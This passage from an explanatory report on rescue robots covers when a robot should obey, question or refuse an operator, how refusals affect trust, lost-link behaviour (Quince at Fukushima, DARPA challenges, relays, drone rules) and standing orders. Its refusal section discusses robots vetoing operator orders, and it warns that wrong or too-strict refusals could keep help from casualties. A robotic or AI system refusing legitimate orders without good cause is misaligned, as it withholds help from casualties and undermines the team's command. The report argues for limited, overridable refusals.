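where the first term covers the cases in which both were right from the start. That is better than either obeying or ignoring the operator. If each question takes 30 seconds, asking adds an average of 14 seconds per fork. If a wrong turn costs ten minutes, asking saves an average of 67 seconds compared with following the robot's own estimate. The 81% is somewhat optimistic, because people tend to stick with their first answer.

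The robot should normally obey when the operator's information about the scene is current, and ask when it is out of date. Staying still until the operator answers is also safer than moving against the command, because the operator can still correct a stopped robot.

### Refusing an order

Briggs and Scheutz's robot considers five questions before it accepts an order: whether it knows how to do the task, whether it is physically able to, whether it can do so now, whether the speaker has the authority to ask, and whether the action is permissible. In a demonstration, a person told a small walking robot at the edge of a surface to go forward. It refused because there was nothing ahead to support it. When the person repeated the order, the robot replied that walking forward was unsafe. The person then promised to catch it, and it agreed and walked.

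A refusal that gives a reason lets the operator supply the missing fact. But the robot accepted the promise without checking it, which would be dangerous in a rescue. An operator under pressure might say that a floor is safe just to get the robot moving, so the robot should ask how they know or test the floor itself.

Some orders are harmless at first but cause trouble later. In *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, Mirsky (2025) gives the example of a guide robot that could safely take the next turn but detects that the route leads to a crossing its blind user can't manage. The robot should suggest another route immediately. A rescue robot could similarly warn that the next three turns will take it out of radio range. The planner in *R-HTN* (2026) goes further by looking for another way to achieve what the user wanted when an order would break one of the planner's fixed rules.

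People should be able to overrule some of a robot's refusals but not others. In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) propose that users may overrule a refusal to accept a danger to themselves, but not to impose one on bystanders, and may risk damaging the machine only in an emergency. Whoever overrules a refusal should have the authority to do so and accept liability for the result. The proposal hasn't been tested. In a rescue, the operator is usually outside and safe while the casualty is in danger. Since the risk isn't to the operator, they couldn't overrule most safety refusals under this scheme.

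That would be too strict, because nearly everything a robot does in rubble carries some risk to a casualty, and so does doing nothing. If the software wrongly predicts that a slab will shift, an absolute veto could keep help away from someone who is bleeding to death. The limits that no order can override should be few and easy to measure, such as never driving over a person or pushing against rubble with more than a set force. For less certain dangers, the robot should describe the risk and let the team leader decide.

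### When a casualty objects

A trapped man who begs the robot to stay has no authority over it. If robots obeyed such pleas, people who could speak would keep them from people who couldn't, who are often in greater danger. But software that treats his words only as an order from an unauthorised speaker could miss vital information, such as that he can smell gas or that his daughter is behind the wall.

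The robot should send his words to the medic and the operator. Unless waiting would endanger someone else, it should give them a few seconds to respond before it leaves. It should also tell him truthfully why it is leaving and whether anyone is coming.

His objection should count for more when the robot is doing something to his body. If he cries out while it is pulling on his arm, it should stop at once and wait for a medic. A conscious adult can normally refuse treatment, and the medic can judge much better than the robot whether he understands the consequences.

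### How people react to a refusal

In *When Robots Say No*, Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested refusals in a firefighting computer game with 38 players. Halfway through, the robot teammate declined a call for help for 30 seconds because it was helping someone else evacuate, which the player couldn't see. Half the players got the message "I'm busy", and the others got a message explaining that the robot had to help someone leave the building first. Players rated their trust in the robot from 1 to 10.

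| | Before the refusal | Just after | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.1 | 4.3 | 6.2 |
| Reason given | 8.0 | 4.7 | 7.9 |

The reason barely reduced the initial drop in trust, but trust recovered almost completely by the end. But "I'm busy" is also curt, so politeness could explain part of the difference. Scores on a longer trust questionnaire, given before and after the game, fell by similar amounts in both groups (6.4 and 5.8 points).

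In *Constructive Disobedience and Trust in Human-Agent Interaction*, Briggs and Wasylyshyn (2025) asked staff at two US Navy centres to read about two warehouse robots and analysed 55 responses. One robot obeyed an order to put a load in front of an emergency exit, and the other refused and explained why. Participants rated the second robot as more trustworthy (3.8 out of 5, compared with 2.8) but slightly less predictable. The refusal in the story was plainly correct, and Briggs and Wasylyshyn warn that wrong refusals might make people trust such a robot less than one that always obeys.

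Neither study involved rescue workers, and the research with rescue workers has mostly been about who steers the robot. Laursen's *Robot to Human* describes an exercise in Italy in which firefighters sent a ground robot into a smoke-filled road tunnel. The robot could have driven through the wreckage by itself while they watched the video for casualties, but most of the time they took manual control within a few metres. *Situational Graphs for Robotic First Responders* (2024) reports that first responders who tried a robot for dismantling drug laboratories liked being able to seize control and preferred "teleoperation first, autonomy second". *Ethical concerns in rescue robotics* (Battistuzzi, Recchiuto and Sgorbissa, 2021) reports that 23 firefighters took part in workshops that Harbers and colleagues held on the values at stake in robot rescue, but what firefighters say in a discussion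 may differ from how they would react if a robot refused an order.

These preferences suggest that firefighters would quickly switch off a robot that often refused without good reason. A training exercise could test this by having a robot refuse some orders correctly and others wrongly, then counting how often the firefighters overrule it in each case.

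## What should a robot do when it loses contact?

In the collapsed apartment block, concrete cuts off the tracked robot's signal while the medic and the search team leader still disagree about where to send it. Until the link returns, the robot can follow only its standing orders and default behaviour. The wireless robot at the World Trade Center and the robot Quince at the Fukushima nuclear plant both stopped when they lost contact, which kept them from doing damage, but neither came back.

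### Cable or radio

Concrete weakens radio waves, and the steel bars inside it reflect part of them. *System for multi-robotic exploration of underground environments* (2021), by a team in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, lists interwoven hallways, tunnels, shielded rooms and thick reinforced walls as features that may make a stable link impossible. The team also found that a failing link usually becomes unstable before it disappears. Only some messages get through, so someone has to decide how many seconds of silence count as a lost link.

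High-frequency radio can carry a lot of data but tends to penetrate walls poorly. *ASAP-MO* (2025) describes field trials with several robots in which a 5 GHz network had trouble penetrating walls, which disrupted contact with a robot inside buildings. In 2011, a robot operator at Fukushima found that a 2.4 GHz radio reached further than a more powerful one at 4.9 GHz, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Fukushima Robot Operator Writes Tell-All Blog*.

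Walls don't block video sent over a cable, and the Fukushima operators soon trained with 300 metres of optical fibre instead of radios. They had to learn not to drive over it. On one mission, a technician from outside the robot team drove a truck over the cable and nearly cut it.

If the cable reel stays at the entrance, the robot has to drag the cable around every corner, and friction at each corner multiplies the pull by e^(μθ), where μ is the friction coefficient and θ is the angle of the bend in radians. With a coefficient of 0.3, one right-angled corner multiplies the pull by 1.6, and six multiply it by 17. A reel on the robot avoids this on the way in, because the cable lies still on the floor behind it. On the way out, the robot has to wind in the cable as fast as it drives, or the slack can catch on something.

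### Quince

Quince was a tracked robot that Japanese universities developed for rescue work, not for nuclear accidents. *災害対応ロボットの実用化と課題* (Koyanagi, 2012), a Japanese article on the practical problems of disaster robots, describes how the developers prepared it for Fukushima. In April 2011 they tested its radios, along with equipment whose use Japan normally restricts, inside a reactor building at another plant. The radios worked only where nothing blocked the line between the two antennas. Staff could use mobile phones in such buildings only because the operator had installed 100 to 250 antennas, and a robot would have needed hundreds of new ones.

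The developers therefore gave Quince about 500 metres of cable, with enough capacity for its seven cameras. According to *運用実績の収集・アーカイブ化*, a mission record from Japan's economy ministry (METI), the original plan was to send a second, wireless Quince ahead of the cabled one. TEPCO used only the cabled robot on site.

Quince's first mission, on 24 June 2011, failed partly because nobody knew the exact width of the stairs. Later missions brought back dust samples, radiation readings and pictures of pipes. On 20 October, the robot climbed to the fifth floor of the Unit 2 reactor building and filmed the area around the fuel pool. On the way back, its cable caught on part of the building on the third floor. The cable winder overloaded and the cable broke.

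Quince's software stopped all its motors within a second of losing contact, as the developers had intended, and the robot was still there the following August. Fetching it would have been dangerous, because Nuclear Engineering International reported radiation of 40 millisieverts per hour on the floor where it stopped. In half an hour, a worker would have received 20 millisieverts, the average yearly limit for nuclear workers in normal times.

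TEPCO lost Quince but kept its readings, because the robot had sent them over the cable during the mission. An automatic return might have saved Quince, but the robot would have had to go down two storeys of steep stairs without an operator, trailing a broken cable. A fall could have blocked the stairs for the next robot.

The developers changed the system before sending two more Quinces in February 2012. They added automatic cable winding and a backup radio, and they worked out a way for one robot to rescue another:

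1. One robot carries out the mission while the other waits near the operator.
2. If the first robot's cable fails, the operator drives the second one close to it.
3. The two robots connect by radio over the short distance between them.
4. The operator drives both robots home through the second one's cable, with unnecessary functions switched off to save capacity.

This is a good plan if the second robot can reach the first without getting its own cable caught, but it requires a second robot that goes unused on most missions.

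Cables continued to cause problems. In July 2012, another robot, Survey Runner, lost its cable link in a basement at Unit 3. METI records that it had completed most of its measurements but was left in the room with its sound equipment. That November, a team planned to use three robots, with a Quince standing by as the rescuer, but the lead robot missed the mission because of a fault in its cable winder. In February 2024, a snake-like robot's cable caught inside its housing and delayed a drone inspection, according to TEPCO (2024).

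### The 2015 network

DARPA deliberately made the connection unreliable in its Robotics Challenge. At the trials in December 2013, the connection alternated between good and bad minutes. *On The Effects of The Variations In Network Characteristics* (2023) reports that bandwidth in the bad minutes was 100 kilobits per second, with a delay of half a second in each direction.

The 2015 finals were harsher. *Degrading the Network at the DARPA Robotics Finals*, by IWL, the company that supplied the equipment, describes two links between the robot and its operators. The first was always on and worked in both directions, but carried only 9,600 bits per second. The second carried pictures and 3D scans from the robot at 300 megabits per second. This fast link stayed open while the robot was outdoors. During the four indoor tasks, it opened for exactly one second at a time, with blackouts of up to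 30 seconds in between. DARPA kept the schedule secret. The blackouts became shorter on average during the run and stopped after 45 minutes.

One burst could carry 300 million bits, which would take almost nine hours on the slow link. A 100-kilobyte compressed photograph would take 83 seconds on that link, but a 100-character text message would take less than a tenth of a second. A robot that could describe what it saw in a few words could therefore report much faster than one that had to send a picture.

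Teams found two main ways to use the bursts. Some made a complete set of pictures and scans small enough to send in a third of a second and sent it three times a second, so at least one set would get through whenever the link opened. Others sent small test messages until one arrived, then used the slow link to tell the robot to start transmitting. That worked only if the slow link wasn't full of other traffic.

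NimbRo combined the two links to give its operators a detailed view from the last burst and a rougher but more current one from the slow link. In *NimbRo Rescue*, Schwarz, Rodehutskors and colleagues (2018) write that this let people steer the robot directly despite the poor connection. The winning team, KAIST, had designed its software for low bandwidth, according to The Robot Report. KAIST finished half a minute before the blackouts would have ended.

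IWL noticed that the more successful robots tended to send the least data and took this as a sign of greater autonomy. But those robots may have just compressed their data better. Boston Engineering's study of the same event also found little connection between autonomy and success.

The finals also left out the hardest case, a complete loss of contact, which may happen to a robot deep in rubble. The slow link was designed to stay open, so an operator could always tell the robot to stop.

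### Stop, go back or carry on

Stopping is the right first reaction to a short interruption. NimbRo's later robot, which operators controlled remotely in an international competition, paused its arms whenever commands arrived more than a tenth of a second late. *Robust Immersive Telepresence and Mobile Telemanipulation* (2023) reports seven pauses in the qualifying run. The team then sent each arm command in duplicate, which cut the pauses to two on the first day of the finals and one on the second. The arms restarted automatically each time.

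If the link stays down, the robot has to decide how long to wait. A robot that lost its signal by driving behind a wall gains nothing by waiting there and should go back. If it was standing still, the cause is probably something else, such as a failed relay or a truck parked in front of an antenna, and the link may return by itself.

When the robot can't tell whether the link will return, it can limit the delay by waiting for as long as the drive back to signal would take, then leaving. Suppose the drive takes four minutes. If the link returns within four minutes, waiting was the fastest option. If it doesn't, the robot makes contact after at most eight minutes, instead of the four it would have taken by leaving immediately. The delay is never more than twice what it would have been if the robot had known when the link would return.

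A robot that loses contact should usually go back to the last point where it had signal rather than to the start, because that point is closer and the robot can resume its search from there. To find it, the robot needs to record signal strength along its route. If the fault is in the operator's equipment, there will be no signal at that point either, and the robot should then continue towards the entrance.

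Returning all the way makes sense when the battery is low or the operator's station has failed. Either kind of return works only if the route is still open. After an aftershock, the way back may be more dangerous than staying put. A cabled robot may also drive over its own cable as it returns. A robot that can't get through should save its battery and switch its radio on at intervals, so that searchers with a relay can find it.

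A robot that keeps searching after it loses contact can cover places that no signal reaches, but nobody can correct its mistakes, and its findings may be lost with it. *Assessing the Search and Rescue Domain as an Applied and Realistic Benchmark* argues that a rescue robot needs a continuous link however autonomous it is. The Subterranean Challenge is the best evidence against that view.

### Relays and delayed reports

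A robot can carry its own radio relays and drop them along the route. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022) describes walking robots that dropped these "breadcrumbs" on the human supervisor's command. The base station, ground robots and breadcrumbs all relayed one another's messages, and the drones used the same network. In the earlier rounds, according to *CERBERUS* (2022), a wheeled rover also carried a strong directional antenna connected to the base.

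A robot that has lost its signal can't receive a person's command to drop a relay. It would be safer for the robot to drop one by itself when the signal falls below a set strength, while the link still works. Its radio can supply the necessary data. In *ACHORD* (2022), a system from another team in the competition, the radios pass measurements of signal strength, noise and lost messages to the software that coordinates the robots.

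Relays also have limits. *Heterogeneous Ground and Air Platforms, Homogeneous Sensing* (2021), by a team from the Australian research agency CSIRO, reports that the team's first relays lost half their capacity at each step along the chain. At that rate, a 40-megabit-per-second link would drop to five after three steps. Until the team redesigned it, the relay dropper also stuck out behind the robot, which matters in a narrow passage.

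The CSIRO team still dropped relays where it could, but it let its robots explore beyond their range rather than depend on a fixed chain. When a robot or group of robots had collected enough important information, it returned to where it could transmit. Robots that were out of contact together could agree on which of them would go. CSIRO tied with CERBERUS for the most objects in the 2021 final, so exploring out of contact was compatible with good results.

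The reports can be small. *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023) gives a total of 125 megabytes for Team MARBLE's hour-long run in the final, including maps, robot positions and all reports of objects. The 2015 network could have carried that in three and a half bursts.

MARBLE's results also show that people were still useful after a delay. The team scored seven objects that its robots had detected without cameras, such as gas or a phone's radio signal. Five of the robots' reports were good enough without correction, with an average position error of 3.3 metres. The supervisor had to correct the positions in the other two. Similarly, a robot could send a first estimate in a casualty report, and a person could improve it later.

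When the robot briefly regains contact, it should first report new casualties and their positions, then send measurements and one picture of each, and then the map. If it sent data in the order collected, a large scan of an empty corridor could delay the message that someone was alive.

These methods have had less testing with rescue teams. The network in *ASAP-MO* had to be set up before the mission, and its developers considered this a limitation at dangerous sites. In October 2026, the US Department of Homeland Security announced that first responders in El Paso, Texas, had assessed a four-legged robot and portable radios that form their own network. Newsroom America's *DHS Tests Robot Dog and Wireless Networks to Extend First Responders' Reach* (2026) gives no figures for range or reliability, so it is evidence of responders' interest but not of how well the radios worked.

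### Rules for drones

A drone can't stop in mid-air for long, and if it falls it may hit someone. Aviation rules therefore require planning for a lost link, but they leave the choice of manoeuvre largely open.

EU Delegated Regulation 2019/945 sets design rules for drones sold in the EU. Untethered drones in classes C1 to C3, which weigh less than 25 kilograms, must have a reliable and predictable way to recover a lost data link or else end the flight with as little danger as possible to people on the ground and other aircraft. Hovering, landing and flying home can all meet this requirement. A fire brigade that buys one of these drones therefore gets the lost-link function, but the EU's general aviation law leaves search and rescue flights by public authorities mostly to national rules.

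In the United States, the Part 107 rules for small drones don't prescribe a manoeuvre either. Before a flight, the pilot must check that the control link works. The pilot must also make sure the drone won't create an undue hazard if they lose control of it for any reason. Public agencies can fly under a separate Federal Aviation Administration authorisation, which normally includes a lost-link procedure. Large drones that carry a transponder use code 7400 to show air traffic controllers that the pilot has lost the link.

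These rules protect the people around a drone rather than the casualty it is looking for. A drone that loses contact is usually set to fly home automatically, which often helps the casualty too because it brings the drone's pictures back. But many drones first climb to a preset height and then navigate by satellite. Inside a damaged building, a drone that did this would hit the ceiling. Outdoors, it might climb into the path of a rescue helicopter. A crew should therefore set the drone to hover or land on indoor flights, and agree on a return height for outdoor flights with whoever coordinates the aircraft.

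### Report now or keep searching?

Suppose a ground robot without signal finds a severely hurt woman. Her chance of survival falls by 2 percentage points a minute until rescuers learn about her. The robot can go straight back to the last point with signal, four minutes away, or search the rest of the building first, which would take ten minutes. It has enough battery for either plan, and it would stay four minutes from signal throughout the search.

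| | Report first | Search first |
|---|---|---|
| Rescuers learn about the woman after | 4 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Rescuers learn about people found later after | 22 minutes | 14 minutes |

Searching first delays the report about the woman by ten minutes and costs her 20 points. Reporting first adds a return trip of eight minutes, which costs each similar casualty the robot finds later 16 points. The plans are equally good when the expected number of later casualties is

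20 / 16 = 1.25

The robot should therefore report first unless it expects to find more than 1.25 such people in the remaining area. If at most one other person could be there, reporting first is always better.

However long the search, the robot should carry on only if it expects to find similar casualties more often than one per round trip to regain signal. With an eight-minute round trip, that means more than 1.25 people in a ten-minute search. The threshold would be five people if signal were one minute away, and half a person if it were ten minutes away.

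Few collapsed buildings would justify carrying on after losing contact at a distance of four minutes, because the ground robots in the deployments described earlier found no living casualties. A school that collapsed during lessons might justify it.

The threshold changes if the casualties differ in urgency. If the first person is stable and loses only half a point a minute, that person loses 5 points when the robot searches first, and the threshold drops to 5 / 16 = 0.31 people. The decision then depends on the robot's estimate of urgency, which may be wrong. The robot should therefore treat people as urgent unless it has good evidence that they are stable.

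The robot could also get stuck during the search. Suppose there is a 10% chance of that, that the woman has a 60% chance of survival if the robot reports her first, and that nobody would find her otherwise. Searching first then costs her

0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 60 = 24 points

Reporting first loses 0.9 × 16 = 14.4 points for each later casualty, because if the robot gets stuck, it fails to report them under either plan. The threshold rises to 24 / 14.4 = 1.67 people. These figures assume that the extra trip over familiar ground is safe.

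A second robot nearby would remove most of the conflict between reporting back and continuing to search, because one robot could return with the findings while the other searched. The CSIRO team's robots could coordinate this among themselves. A relay that brought the signal closer would also help.

A delay does no harm if rescuers couldn't act on the report anyway. If the commander knows every crew will be busy for the next hour, the robot might as well finish its search. The robot can't receive this information after the link fails, so the commander has to include it in the standing order.

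In the apartment block, the rescuers already know about both people, so the robot doesn't need to go back to report them. But it could spend a minute measuring the still person's breathing, which the medic has asked for, and then return to where the radio last worked. That would give the medic the measurement and let the team leader decide where the robot goes next. Driving towards the knocking would take it further from the still person and from where the radio last worked.

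### What the robot may decide alone

A robot without contact should be allowed to take steps that people can easily reverse and that endanger nobody. It can stop, retrace its route, drop a relay, assess a casualty without touching them and save the results. It can also play a message saying that it has found the person and is going to report their position. The message shouldn't promise that help is coming, because the robot can't confirm that without contact.

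Other decisions should wait until the robot is back in contact:

- putting a casualty in the expectant category, or dropping them from the list
- declaring a space empty so that crews leave it
- moving rubble or pulling on a person
- entering an area that the commander has closed
- using the battery power reserved for the return

Waiting can also do harm. If a person is bleeding heavily and the robot carries a tourniquet, it may be too late to help by the time the robot contacts a medic. Once tests have shown that the robot can perform such an action safely, someone with medical authority could approve it before the mission for clearly defined cases. No robot described so far has met that condition in a real disaster.

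The incident commander, or someone the commander has named, should set the standing order for each mission, because the right response differs between a stable concrete building and one that may collapse again. For the apartment block, it could read as follows:

1. After five seconds without a message from the operator, stop.
2. If the link failed while the robot was moving, go back to the last point with signal at once. Otherwise wait two minutes first.
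3. If there is no signal there, return to the entrance.
4. If the robot finds a living casualty that nobody knows about, measure their breathing for up to one minute and then go back to report.
5. Don't search beyond radio range unless the commander has approved it for this building and set a time for the robot to be back.

The time in the last rule also helps the people outside. If the robot is due at 10:40 and hasn't appeared, they know something has gone wrong and can decide whether to send another one. The operator should practise the order by switching off the radio during an exercise, because a return function that has never run in rubble may fail the first time someone needs it.

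### Old orders

When the link returns, the robot may receive steering commands that queued up while it was out of contact, such as five presses of "forward" from an operator who got no response. It should discard them and stay where it is until it receives a new command. The equipment at the 2015 finals similarly deleted any pictures and scans still queued when a blackout began.

A robot should, however, obey an order to stop or leave even if it arrives late. If the commander ordered all robots out of the building because a wall was moving, a robot that receives the message ten minutes later should still leave. Stopping unnecessarily usually wastes a little time, while ignoring an evacuation order could mean losing the robot or blocking people trying to get out. If the way out now leads past the moving wall, the robot should stop and ask.

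Task orders may go out of date while a robot is out of contact. Suppose the team leader sent the robot towards the knocking at 10:02, the robot lost contact at 10:03, and a crew reached the person at 10:15. When contact returns at 10:20, the robot still has the order in memory, but the order is no longer needed. Before resuming it, the robot should report where it is, what it has found and which orders it still holds, so that the operator can confirm or cancel each one.

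The robot also has to learn what it missed. The commander may have closed a stairwell, or another operator may have taken over the controls, so the robot should load changes to its standing orders and check who has authority over it before it moves. These steps should not delay its first message. If the robot has found someone alive, it should send that person's position as soon as the link opens, because the link may last only a second.
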